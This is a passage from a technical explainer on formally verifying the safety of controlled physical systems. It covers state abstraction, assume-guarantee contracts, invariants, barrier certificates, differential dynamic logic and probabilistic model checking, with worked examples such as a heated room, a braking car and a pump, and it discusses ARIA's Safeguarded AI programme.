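| 24 to 26 | 23.1 to 25.9 | 22–24, 24–26 |

Every band in the table leads only to bands in the table, so a room that starts between 14 and 26 degrees always stays in that range. The modeller has proved this by checking six cases. Checking single steps is enough because an abstract model that matches every real step also matches every sequence of steps.

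The true limits are tighter. A room that starts between 15 and 25 degrees never leaves that range, since even at 25 degrees the largest disturbance gives $0.9 \times 25 + 2.5 = 25$. So a room that starts at 20 never goes above 25.5, but these bands can't be used to prove it, because the abstract room can enter the band from 24 to 26, where 24.1 and 25.9 count as the same state.

Grouping temperatures into bands also loses information about how fast the room can warm. In the abstract model, the room can go from the 20–22 degree band to the 24–26 degree band in two hours. The real room needs at least 11 hours to get from 22 degrees to above 24, even with the largest disturbance every hour. The grouping has broken the Markov assumption, because a room that has just entered the 22–24 band from below is at 22.3 degrees at most and cannot leave at the top an hour later. A model that gave each change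 of band one fixed probability would miss this dependence on the previous band. The nondeterministic model is still sound, because it allows for every temperature in the band.

Narrower bands can give more accurate limits. With 1-degree bands, and a temperature on a boundary counted in the lower band, we can prove the exact limits of 15 and 25. Halving the width only doubles the number of bands here, but in a model with six variables, halving every width multiplies the number of cases by 64. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but less accurate in its predictions.

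### People as sets of permitted behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using nondeterminism to model people and other highly complex systems, because nobody has a mathematical model of a person. They argue that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, which would be a strange basis for a safety proof.

Allowing more possible behaviour in the environment model can restrict what the AI system may do. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the specification forbids it to touch anyone while it is moving. It needs one second and 1 metre to stop. If people in the model can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, someone could come 2 metres closer in that time, so the robot must start braking when a person is 3 metres away. If people can also run at 8 metres a second,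 the distance becomes 9 metres. With a person 3 metres away, the robot could then move at only about 0.7 metres a second, even though almost nobody in a warehouse runs towards a robot that fast.

The designer could instead assume that people never walk towards a moving robot. Then 1 metre is enough and the robot is much more useful, but the guarantee doesn't cover somebody who walks towards it while looking at a phone. The proof is correct in all three cases, but the permitted behaviours differ in how many real people they include.

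Groups make the problem worse. If each of ten people has three possible moves, there are 59,049 combinations at every step, and verification has to cover the worst one, in which everyone closes in on the robot at once. A modeller can rule out combinations that seem absurd, but each exclusion adds an assumption about how people behave.

Physics limits what a person near a robot can do in one second, but no such limit applies to how a reader can respond to a chatbot's message. If the model permits every possible response, it includes a harmful one to almost any message, so only a chatbot that never answers can pass verification. The approach therefore seems much more promising for machines near people than for systems that mainly affect what people believe or decide.

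### Joining component models

A model of a large system can be far too big to check even when each part is simple. For example, a corridor of 50 rooms with six temperature bands each has more than $10^{38}$ combinations. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Capucci and Myers trace to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, checks the parts separately. Each part has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

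For a Moore machine, Capucci and Myers reduce a safety contract to two conditions:

$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

Here $\varphi$ defines the safe states, $\alpha$ is the assumption about the input $i$, and $\gamma$ is the guarantee about what others observe. From a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state, and every safe state meets the guarantee. The heated room satisfies such a contract, since a temperature between 15 and 25 stays in that range if the disturbance $w$ stays within 0.5.

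Now put two of these rooms side by side. Part of the disturbance in the first room comes through the wall from the second, whose temperature is $y$, and the rest, $d$, comes from the weather:

$$w = 0.05\,(y - 20) + d, \qquad -0.25 \leq d \leq 0.25$$

If $y$ is between 15 and 25, the wall contributes at most 0.25, so the total stays within 0.5, as the first room's contract assumes. The second room has the same contract with the roles swapped. Capucci and Myers prove the general rule behind this step: the contract for the whole follows if the parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world together imply every part's assumption.

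The argument for each room's safety now assumes that the other room is safe. The two arguments can rely on each other because the neighbour's temperature this hour affects the room only in the next hour, and because both rooms start in range. Without the delay, the reasoning would fail, because "the first room is safe now if the second is" and "the second is safe now if the first is" are both true when neither room is safe. Moore machines have the delay built in, since the observation depends only on the present state, and an input can change that state only at the next step.

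Continuous time has no next step for a proof to rely on. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that circular reasoning between contracts can then fail to establish even a conclusion that seems obvious. Suppose two quantities start at zero and follow $dx/dt = \sqrt{y}$ and $dy/dt = \sqrt{x}$. Each stays at zero as long as the other does, so both contracts hold. But $x = y = t^2/4$ also solves the equations, and in that solution both quantities leave zero immediately. The equations can have more than one solution from the same start because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) divides time into steps by finding a fixed length of time, $\delta$, such that safety during one interval of that length carries over to the next.

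As Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) note in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, finding contracts is harder than using them, especially when every part can affect every other. In the two-room example, a contract of 16 to 24 degrees fails because a neighbour at 24 and a sunny hour together add 0.45, while a room at 24 can absorb only 0.4. If the wall lets through twice as much heat, no limits work, because all the heat that leaves one room enters the other and the sun can warm the pair indefinitely. Ghasemi and colleagues search for workable contracts automatically, for linear systems that change in discrete steps and whose parts affect each other only weakly.

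When two stochastic machines run side by side, Capucci and Myers multiply their probabilities, which treats the machines as independent. If two gauges each fail with probability 1 in 1,000, the model gives a one in a million chance that both fail together. But if both run off the same fuse, and a blown fuse is the usual cause of failure, the true figure is close to 1 in 1,000. The modeller has to include the fuse as a component, because multiplying the probabilities doesn't account for it.

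Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, addresses how a system's states at different times depend on each other. Suppose a valve has a 1% chance of being stuck in any given hour. If it is either stuck for life or never stuck, the chance that it is stuck at some point in 100 hours is 1%. If it sticks or comes free independently each hour, the chance is about 63%. A model needs the joint distribution over different moments to tell these cases apart, because their hourly probabilities are the same. Wang proposes building these joint distributions for a whole system from those of its parts, assuming that the parts are independent once their shared quantities are fixed. The construction can also represent choices without probabilities, though Wang describes its use for safer AI as still hypothetical.

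### ARIA's bet on one language

A power grid has switches, continuous currents, random faults and perhaps a neural controller, so no single family of models suits all of it. In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann argues that choosing one existing modelling language would limit the possible applications too early. The programme instead seeks a "meta-ontology", a common foundation in which people and AI agents can express and combine many modelling languages.

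The foundation should handle deterministic, random and nondeterministic change, and uncertainty with or without probabilities. It should also allow systems with infinitely many states or even infinitely many dimensions. Ammann hopes to make this possible with category theory, the mathematics of objects and the ways of composing the maps between them, which treats circuits, Petri nets and hybrid automata alike as diagrams. Ammann promises a reference definition of the languages, with precise meanings, rules for composing models and a format that supports version control, and compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, on which the database language SQL is based.

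The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised AI and put more effort into the modelling and verification tools. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by the mathematician John Baez, reported that all but a few of the theory teams had left the main project and could work on whatever they liked. The remaining work covered software for programming with categories, a general theory of building systems from parts, and some example applications. Baez also wrote that Myers, Capucci and others were due to finish a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects*, an undated page, still describes a "dissertation-length definition" as the intended output. Myers's research organisation,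 the Topos Institute, did not announce such a document in the titles of its blog posts from June to early November 2026, but it may have appeared elsewhere.

The public parts of the theory include a general framework, set out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), and contract rules by Capucci and Myers that build on it. The rules cover only the requirement that a system stay in safe states. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools and richer specifications to future work. In *Category Theory*, a 2026 online discussion in which Capucci took part, one contributor remarked that systems with one shared clock and systems with many separate clocks seem to need different rules of composition.

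CatColab is a working software tool in which people collaborate to build models as diagrams. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) let users join Petri nets, which describe how tokens move between places. In its example, a user takes a standard epidemic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people and attaches a vaccination step to the susceptible group without rebuilding the rest. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), released in June, extended composition to all of the tool's modelling languages and let users build and simulate their own systems of polynomial differential equations. Support for agent-based models and for equations describing quantities spread over space was still planned.

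Neither release adds a way to prove that a model stays safe. CatColab can derive the equations of a composed epidemic model and simulate them, but each simulation shows only one trajectory for one set of numbers. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves about a year to connect these models to proofs.

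## How can a system be proved safe on every trajectory?

A model with a range of starting states or disturbances usually allows infinitely many trajectories, so an engineer can't prove a system safe by simulating each one. The engineer has to state exactly what every trajectory must do, then find a way to check all of them together.

### Requirements about time

Linear temporal logic is a notation for requirements about time. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". As Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, define them, $\mathsf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds after one step, $\mathsf{G}\,p$ that it holds at all future times, and $\mathsf{F}\,p$ that it holds at some future time. The formula $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ means that $q$ holds at some time and $p$ holds until then. Chip designers use the same logic to specify circuits. For a drone that delivers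 a parcel, typical requirements look like this:

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crash}$ | The drone never crashes |
| Eventually reach | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered}$ | The parcel arrives at some point |
| Reach while avoiding | $\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{delivered}$ | The parcel arrives, and the drone doesn't crash before then |

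The last formula allows the drone to crash on the way home. To rule that out, the engineer would write $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crash} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered}$.

A recording of a flight can show that a drone broke the rule against crashing, but no recording, however long, can show that it broke the rule $\mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered}$, because the parcel might still arrive later. If the rule set a one-hour deadline, a one-hour recording would be enough to check it. The two rules therefore need different proofs. To prove that something never happens, engineers usually look for a set of states that the system cannot leave. To prove that something eventually happens, they look for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

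### The invariant argument

To prove safety with an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves, an engineer checks three things:

1. Every starting state is in the set.
2. From any state in the set, whatever the system and its environment do next leads to another state in the set.
3. Every state in the set is safe.

This list covers only one step into the future, but the same check applies after every step, so the proof holds for any number of steps.

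*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) applies the argument to a car that must not pass a stop sign. The same reasoning applies to any stationary obstacle. The car drives towards the obstacle at speed $v$ from distance $d$. At least once every $T$ seconds, its controller chooses to accelerate at rate $A$, brake at rate $B$ or, if the car has already stopped, stay put. The car is safe as long as $d \geq 0$.

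The set of all states with $d \geq 0$ is not an invariant, because it includes cars that are already too close to stop. The invariant has to exclude them, so it must take account of the stopping distance. A braking car stops after $v/B$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so it needs $v^2/2B$ metres. This suggests the invariant

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

The proof assumes that the car starts in this set. Every state in the set is safe because the right-hand side of the inequality is never negative. The remaining step is to check that the car never leaves the set, with one case for each choice the controller can make. If the car stays still, nothing changes. If it brakes, both sides of the inequality shrink at $v$ metres per second, so a car that could stop in time still can.

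Acceleration is the difficult case. In $T$ seconds the car covers $vT + AT^2/2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v + AT$, and it must then still have room to brake:

$$d \geq vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}$$

Multiplying out the square gives the rule that Quesel and colleagues use:

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2} + Tv\right)$$

If the controller accelerates only when this holds, the car never leaves the invariant. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, can brake at 5 and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and has a control interval of half a second. The rule then requires $40 + 1.4 \times 10.25 = 54.35$ metres. This is the 10.25 metres the car covers while accelerating plus the 44.1 it needs to brake from 21 metres a second. At 50 metres the car is still safe but may not accelerate, because after accelerating for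 half a second it would need 44.1 metres to stop and have only 39.75.

Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed buffer added to the plain stopping distance is large enough to cover the controller's delay in every case. With these numbers, the buffer would have to be 14.35 metres at 20 metres a second and 28.35 metres at 40. Uncertainty about the brakes also increases the required distance. If they might deliver anything from 4 to 5 metres per second squared, the rule has to use 4, and the car may accelerate only if it is at least 65.4 metres away.

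The invariant is also no stricter than necessary. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, shows that $v^2 \leq 2Bd$ holds exactly when a car that brakes from now on never passes the obstacle. This equivalence reduces a question about the whole braking trajectory to a check of the car's current state. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses the same kind of invariant for a safety controller that lets another controller drive until the remaining distance gets too short and then brakes.

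### Computing the reachable states

Finding the car's invariant required knowing about stopping distances. Reachability analysis needs less insight, because it computes where the system can go. A tool starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains all the starting states. It then computes a new shape that contains every state the system can reach in the next short interval under any permitted disturbance. If the new shape contains no unsafe state, the tool repeats the calculation from that shape.

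The heated room's hourly temperature follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 2 + w_t$, with $w_t$ between −0.5 and 0.5. If it starts between 19 and 21 degrees, it is between 18.6 and 21.4 after an hour, and between about 15.3 and 24.7 after a day. If anything up to 26 degrees is safe, the room is safe for the day. But the range gets slightly wider every hour, so the tool could continue forever without proving that the room is safe for all time. Starting with a wider range helps. A room between 14 and 26 degrees is between 14.1 and 25.9 an hour later. The new range lies inside the starting range, so the starting range is an invariant and the proof holds for all time.

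The room is an easy case because its heating brings different temperatures closer together. Many systems instead push nearby states apart. If differences grow at a rate of 1 per second, a set with an initial width of 0.01 has this width after 10 seconds:

$$0.01 \times e^{10} \approx 220$$

If the units are metres, a position known to within a centimetre has become a range of 220 metres, which very likely includes something unsafe. Better sensors don't help much, because measuring the starting position a hundred times more precisely delays this growth by only 4.6 seconds.

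Some of the growth can come from the method rather than the system. If a tool is given only the bound that differences change at a rate of at most 1 per second, it has to allow for a width of 220 even if the differences really shrink at that rate. The shape of the enclosure can also add growth. Suppose a system only rotates its states around a point, and a tool encloses them in an upright square after every eighth of a turn. Each new square must be 1.41 times as wide as the last to contain the tilted one, so after 20 steps the enclosure is 1,024 times as wide as the real set, which hasn't grown.

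To reduce this error, tools can use zonotopes, which are projections of higher-dimensional cubes. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses them because a linear map turns one zonotope into another exactly, so a rotation adds no error, though nonlinear equations generally still add some.

Reachability tools need concrete numbers or ranges for the starting states and disturbances, and how far ahead they can check depends on the equations. Quesel and colleagues describe the tools available in 2015. Uppaal handles models whose continuous variables are all clocks, and it can search them exhaustively. SpaceEx handles linear equations but may never finish. Flow* handles nonlinear equations up to a chosen time and number of mode switches. HSolver has no time limit but is meant for systems with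 few variables. When such a tool reports a possible violation, a person has to check whether the system can reach the unsafe state or whether that state lies only in the tool's enlarged set.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing where trajectories go. It is a function $h$ that assigns a number to every state, and in the version that Kranzlmüller and colleagues use, it has to meet three conditions:

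$$h(x) > 0 \text{ for every unsafe state } x$$
$$h(x) \leq 0 \text{ for every starting state } x$$
$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \text{ for every } x \text{ with } h(x) = 0$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, and $\nabla h \cdot f$ is the rate at which $h$ changes along a trajectory. The system starts where $h \le 0$, and every unsafe state has $h > 0$. To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to cross from $h = 0$ to positive values, but $h$ is decreasing along every trajectory wherever $h = 0$.

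The heated room has a barrier certificate too. In continuous time its temperature might follow $dx/dt = -0.105\,(x - 20) + w$, where $w$ is the disturbance in degrees per hour. Let $h(x) = (x - 20)^2 - 25$, which is zero at 15 and 25 degrees, so the third condition only has to be checked at those two temperatures. At 25 degrees, $h$ changes at the rate $10w - 5.25$, which is negative if $w$ is below 0.525. At 15 degrees, the rate is negative if $w$ is above −0.525. So as long as the disturbance stays between those limits, a room that starts between 15 and 25 degrees never leaves that range.

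Small changes to the conditions can make the method unsound. Suppose a point moves right at speed 1, starts at −1 or further left, and must not reach 1. The function $h(x) = x^3$ is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. At $x = 0$ its rate of change is zero. If the third condition allowed zero, $h$ would count as a proof of safety, even though a point that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe region in two seconds.

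Lyapunov functions prove that a system settles down. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, give the conditions for a system with a resting point $x_e$:

$$V(x_e) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \ \text{ for every other } x \text{ in the region}$$

$V$ behaves like energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. Without a disturbance, the room has the Lyapunov function $(x - 20)^2$, which falls whenever the temperature is not 20 degrees. The temperature approaches 20 degrees without reaching it, but it comes within any chosen distance, which is enough for most requirements of the form $\mathsf{F}\,p$.

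A trajectory can leave the region where the conditions hold even while $V$ is falling. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) therefore requires all the starting states to lie in a set where $V$ is at most some constant $c$, and that whole set to lie inside the region. If the set also contains no unsafe states, $V$ alone proves that the system avoids them and gets as close as required to its resting point.

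Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions cover an unlimited time horizon, but they require a model written as equations, and someone has to find a suitable function. Abate and colleagues note that there is no general method for automatically constructing Lyapunov functions for nonlinear equations. A failed search does not rule out a suitable function, because it may have a form that nobody tried. If the model allows harm at all, as the water tank's does after enough false readings, no barrier certificate exists, and only a probabilistic version can help.

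Checking a proposed function is easier than finding one. A common way to check is to use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of constraints, to search for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the function is a valid certificate. In practice, many tools loosen the conditions to get an answer, for example by ignoring a small area around the resting point, replacing a cosine with a polynomial, or accepting a result with a numerical tolerance.

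Cao and colleagues checked certificates that five existing tools had found for 19 of 51 systems under the tools' own conditions. Only 11 of the 19 passed a check of the exact conditions. Four failed, and the check was inconclusive for the other four. A system whose certificate failed may still be safe, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving properties of systems that mix computation with continuous motion. The car and its controller look like this:

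$$\text{ctrl} = (?\text{safe};\ a := A)\ \cup\ (?v = 0;\ a := 0)\ \cup\ (a := -B)$$
$$\text{plant} = t := 0;\ (d' = -v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \geq 0 \wedge t \leq T)$$

The symbol $\cup$ is a free choice, and a question mark is a test that ends the run if its condition is false. Here "safe" is the rule for acceleration. In the plant, a prime marks a rate of change. The conditions after the ampersand limit how long the motion continues, so that the controller gets its turn after at most $T$ seconds and the car doesn't roll backwards when it brakes. The safety claim, for any positive $A$, $B$ and $T$ and a speed that is not negative at the start, is

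$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2B} \ \to\ [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ d \geq 0$$

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run.

A prover such as KeYmaera breaks this formula down with a fixed set of rules. The loop rule replaces the star with the three checks on an invariant. The rule for choices then splits the controller into accelerating, staying put and braking, and for each the prover inserts the chosen value of $a$ into the equations of motion. Those equations have simple solutions, so the prover can replace them with formulas for $d$ and $v$ at time $t$. This leaves inequalities between polynomials, like the ones worked out by hand for the car, and algorithms exist that can decide any such inequality.

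If an equation has no simple solution, the prover can compare rates of change. A quantity that starts above another and always grows at least as fast will stay above it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies this to a braking system in which a quantity $f(x)$ depends on the position $x$ in a way that is not fully known. The proof assumes only that $f$ changes by at most $k$ per metre. At speed $v$, $f$ therefore changes by at most $kv$ per second, so an estimate $y$ that starts at or above $f$ and grows by $kv$ per second remains an upper bound.

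The results hold for unlimited time and every permitted value of the symbols, so one proof about the car covers any permitted combination of brakes, engine and control interval. A car that never moves satisfies the safety claim, so Platzer also uses the logic to show that the controller isn't too cautious to be useful. The added claim is that the car can drive past any given point on the road if the stoplight is far enough away.

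A failed proof can also show which condition is missing. When Quesel and colleagues removed the safety rule and ran the prover, the proof got stuck on the missing condition $B \geq v^2/2d$, which is the car's invariant in another form. The prover also produced a counterexample in which a car travelling at 986 metres a second starts 23 metres before the stop sign and is about 76 metres past it a tenth of a second later.

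The method needs an invariant, which a person often has to supply, although some quite complex proofs have needed no human help, including one about the European Train Control System. The final inequalities can also take too long to decide, since in the worst case the time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Quesel and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out detail that the proof doesn't need. For example, a realistic formula for braking, with friction and air resistance, would add five variables to the car's model, while a range of possible braking strengths adds one.

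A more worrying failure is a correct proof that doesn't establish what its author thinks it does. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. If the model includes the condition "speed at most the set speed" among the limits on the car's motion, the prover accepts even a controller that always accelerates, because the model leaves out any motion above the set speed.

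*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a less obvious case. The controller only checks that the car won't pass the obstacle before the next control decision, which doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time. But the model picks a new position for the obstacle each time the control loop repeats, and discards any position too close for the car to stop. The obstacle keeps moving out of the way, so the proof succeeds even though the controller is faulty. To catch such mistakes, an engineer can replace the controller with an obviously bad one and see whether the proof still succeeds.

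The model should also include disturbances, such as a slope that weakens the brakes. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, argue that a proof should cover all permitted disturbances and not just the likely ones, because one with a 5% probability could well occur on a long drive. Their version of the car accelerates only if it could still stop under the worst disturbance.

### What no algorithm can decide

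Any of these methods can end without an answer, and no method can avoid this for every hybrid system. Hybrid systems can simulate any computer program. A variable with the value $1/2^n$ can store the number $n$, for instance, and halving the variable adds one to $n$. The system can be designed to enter an unsafe state exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could decide the safety of every hybrid system could then also decide whether every program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

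*Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) describes an earlier result that the problem stays undecidable even for robust systems, in which any run close enough to an accepted run must be accepted too. Undecidability therefore does not depend on perfect precision, such as telling $1/2^{100}$ from zero, which a real machine could not do. Platzer adds that even for very simple classes of systems, no algorithm can be relied on to confirm every safe system eventually, and none can be relied on to expose every unsafe one.

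A more restricted model can make the problem decidable. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) and *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) review several classes of restricted models, and *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) examines whether a time limit helps make the problem decidable.

| Continuous variables in the model | Can an algorithm always decide reachability? |
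|---|---|
| Clocks that all run at the same speed | Yes |
| Clocks that can pause | No |
| Variables with a fixed rate in each mode, reset whenever the rate changes | Yes |
| Variables whose rates lie in fixed ranges and are never negative, up to a time limit | Yes |
| The same, but with both positive and negative rates | No |

A small change to a model can make its safety undecidable. For example, safety is decidable for a model with ordinary clocks, but not for one whose clocks can pause. Limiting the time period doesn't always make it decidable, partly because a hybrid system can switch modes many times in a short period.

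These results show that no single algorithm works for every system in a class, so a verifier that has to accept any design will sometimes have to return "unknown". A particular system may still have a proof. The car with its stop sign, for example, is a hybrid system, and its proof fits on a page. An engineer who is free to choose the design can also choose one that is easy to prove safe.

### Neural certificates

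Certificates are hard to find but easy to check, so AI can do the searching. Ammann expects that a certificate for something like a neural network that controls a power grid will be impossible to write by hand but may be feasible to train. The Safeguarded AI programme's software is therefore meant to store certificates alongside the models they certify and to feed counterexamples from failed attempts back into the search.

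Abate and colleagues set out a standard version of this process. A learner trains a small network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at a random sample of states. An SMT solver then looks for a violation anywhere in the region. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and some random nearby points to the sample and trains again. The process ends when the solver proves there are no violations.

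In one worked example, two variables follow $\dot{x} = -x + xy$ and $\dot{y} = -y$, and the aim is to prove stability within a circle of radius 100. The first network satisfied the conditions at all the sampled points, but the solver found a state where it failed. The second network failed at a different state. The third passed, so the result holds for every point in the circle. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, and larger regions tend to be harder. In timing tests, a network with ten hidden neurons needed 0.2 seconds for a radius of 10 and 72 seconds for a radius of 500. Networks with two hidden layers all ran out of time at a radius of 500.

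Giacobbe and colleagues extended the idea to requirements in temporal logic. They build a small automaton that tracks the system and visits certain marked states infinitely often only if a run violates the requirement. They then train a network to produce a number that never rises and that falls whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. Once a solver has confirmed that the number behaves this way at every possible step, no run can violate the requirement, because the number cannot fall forever. They tested the method on 194 verification tasks for digital circuits. For any time limit below five hours, it completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool. A circuit has finitely many states and an exactly known update rule, so these tasks avoid much of the difficulty of modelling a physical environment.

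Kranzlmüller and colleagues removed the separate checking stage by training a barrier certificate on whole sets of states, enclosed in zonotopes, instead of on sampled points. The training error is an upper bound on how badly the network could violate any of the three conditions, so an error of zero proves that all three hold. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 systems with two to nine variables. For a linear system with eight variables, it took an average of 1.0 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 47.7 seconds on the same system and succeeded in eight of ten runs.

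The method isn't always faster. On one system with only two variables, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1. The perfect success rate also depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. In further tests on that two-variable system, the number of successful runs out of ten varied from none to nine, depending on network size and how finely the method divided the states. Eight or nine variables is still small. A standard model of a quadcopter has 12, and a controller that uses camera images has many thousands of inputs.

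Cao and colleagues replaced the trained network with a language model that writes certificates as ordinary formulas. In one of their examples, the system must start within 0.6 of the origin and stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the function $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which in their version is positive on the safe side and puts the barrier on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a proof for the proof checker Lean, which accepted the model's third attempt.

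For 81 of 105 systems, this approach produced certificates that met the exact conditions. Solvers alone did so for 57, and Lean alone for 60. Solvers were very fast on polynomial systems, while Lean was more useful for systems with functions such as cosines. The combined approach succeeded on only 8 of 14 new systems built to have many variables.

FOSSIL's success rate depends heavily on which systems it is tested on. It could handle 49 of the systems in this collection and found certificates under its own conditions for only 8 of them, but it succeeded in at least 70% of runs on every system that Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried. Cao and colleagues argue that most earlier test collections contain systems with few variables and simple equations because solvers can manage those.

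## How can the probability of harm be bounded over time?

No barrier certificate exists for a system that random events could make unsafe, and that includes most physical systems. Engineers often model wind with a bell curve, which gives every size of gust some probability, and almost any component can break. An engineer can still prove that harm will never happen by assuming that gusts stay below 30 metres a second and that nothing breaks, but the proof then doesn't cover stronger gusts or broken components. The alternative is to keep these rare events in the model and prove that harm is unlikely.

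A bound on the probability of harm needs a time limit. If a machine has a one in a million chance of failing in any hour, its chance of failing is about 0.9% over a year and 58% over a century, and over unlimited time it is certain to fail.

### Requirements with probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, adds probabilities and time limits to temporal logic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it as a language for safety specifications. A typical formula is

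$$\mathsf{P}_{\leq 0.01}\,[\,\mathsf{F}^{\leq 100}\ \text{fail}\,]$$

which means that the probability of a failure within the next 100 steps is at most 1%. One formula can also contain another:

$$\mathsf{P}_{\geq 1}\,[\,\mathsf{G}\,(\text{warning} \to \mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.99}\,[\,\mathsf{F}^{\leq 5}\ \text{stopped}\,])\,]$$

A specification can require that whenever a warning light is on, the machine has at least a 99% chance of stopping within five steps. This bound applies separately to every state in which the light is on, so if the state includes the weather, excellent braking in sunshine can't make up for poor braking in fog.

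### Working backwards from failure

Probabilistic model checkers, such as Storm and PRISM, calculate these probabilities by starting at the end. Take the pump that is good, worn or broken, with a 5% daily chance of wear and, once worn, a 20% daily chance of breaking. Let $V_k(s)$ be the probability that a pump in state $s$ breaks within $k$ days if nobody services it. A broken pump always has the value 1. With no days left, the other two states have the value 0. Each further day needs only the results for the day before:

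$$V_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V_k(s')$$

For a good pump with three days left, this gives $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.36 = 0.0275$.

| Days left | Good pump | Worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.0275 | 0.488 |
| 7 | 0.139 | 0.790 |

The method does not list a system's possible histories one by one, and in many models their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the owner can choose between actions, the model checker calculates the sum for each action and keeps the smallest, which also identifies the safest action. If the environment can make choices that have no assigned probabilities, the model checker keeps the largest sum.

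For an unlimited horizon, the model checker repeats the calculation until the values barely change. These values approach the true probability of harm from below, so a program that stops too early will underestimate the risk. For example, an unserviced pump is certain to break eventually, but its value after seven rounds is only 0.139. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) lists several improved methods that address this problem. One of them, interval iteration, also calculates an upper bound that decreases towards the true value.

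### When the probabilities are uncertain

The pump's owner is unlikely to know that the chance of wear is exactly 5%. An interval Markov decision process replaces the exact probability of each step with a lower and an upper limit. For each state and action, all the probability distributions within these limits form a credal set.

Suppose a component's chance of failing at each step lies between 0.001 and 0.002. Its chance of failing within 100 steps then lies between $1 - 0.999^{100}$ (about 9.5%) and $1 - 0.998^{100}$ (about 18.1%). A safety guarantee has to use the higher figure.

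With more than two outcomes, the worst case takes a little more work to find, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all be at their upper limits. Suppose a good pump stays good with probability 0.90 to 0.97, becomes worn with probability 0.02 to 0.08 and breaks at once with probability 0.001 to 0.01. The method that Suilen and colleagues describe starts with the lower limits, which add up to 0.921, and assigns the remaining 0.079 to the worst outcomes first. This raises the probability of breaking to its limit of 0.01 and the probability of wear to its limit of 0.08. The last 0.01 goes to the good state, raising its probability to 0.91. The model checker does this at every step of the backward calculation, so an interval model takes only slightly longer to check than an ordinary one.

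Suilen and colleagues require the lower limit on the probability of any possible step to be above zero. Otherwise, a tiny change in a probability could completely change the long-run result. For example, if a pump's daily chance of breaking rises from 0 to 0.0001, its chance of eventually breaking rises from 0 to 1.

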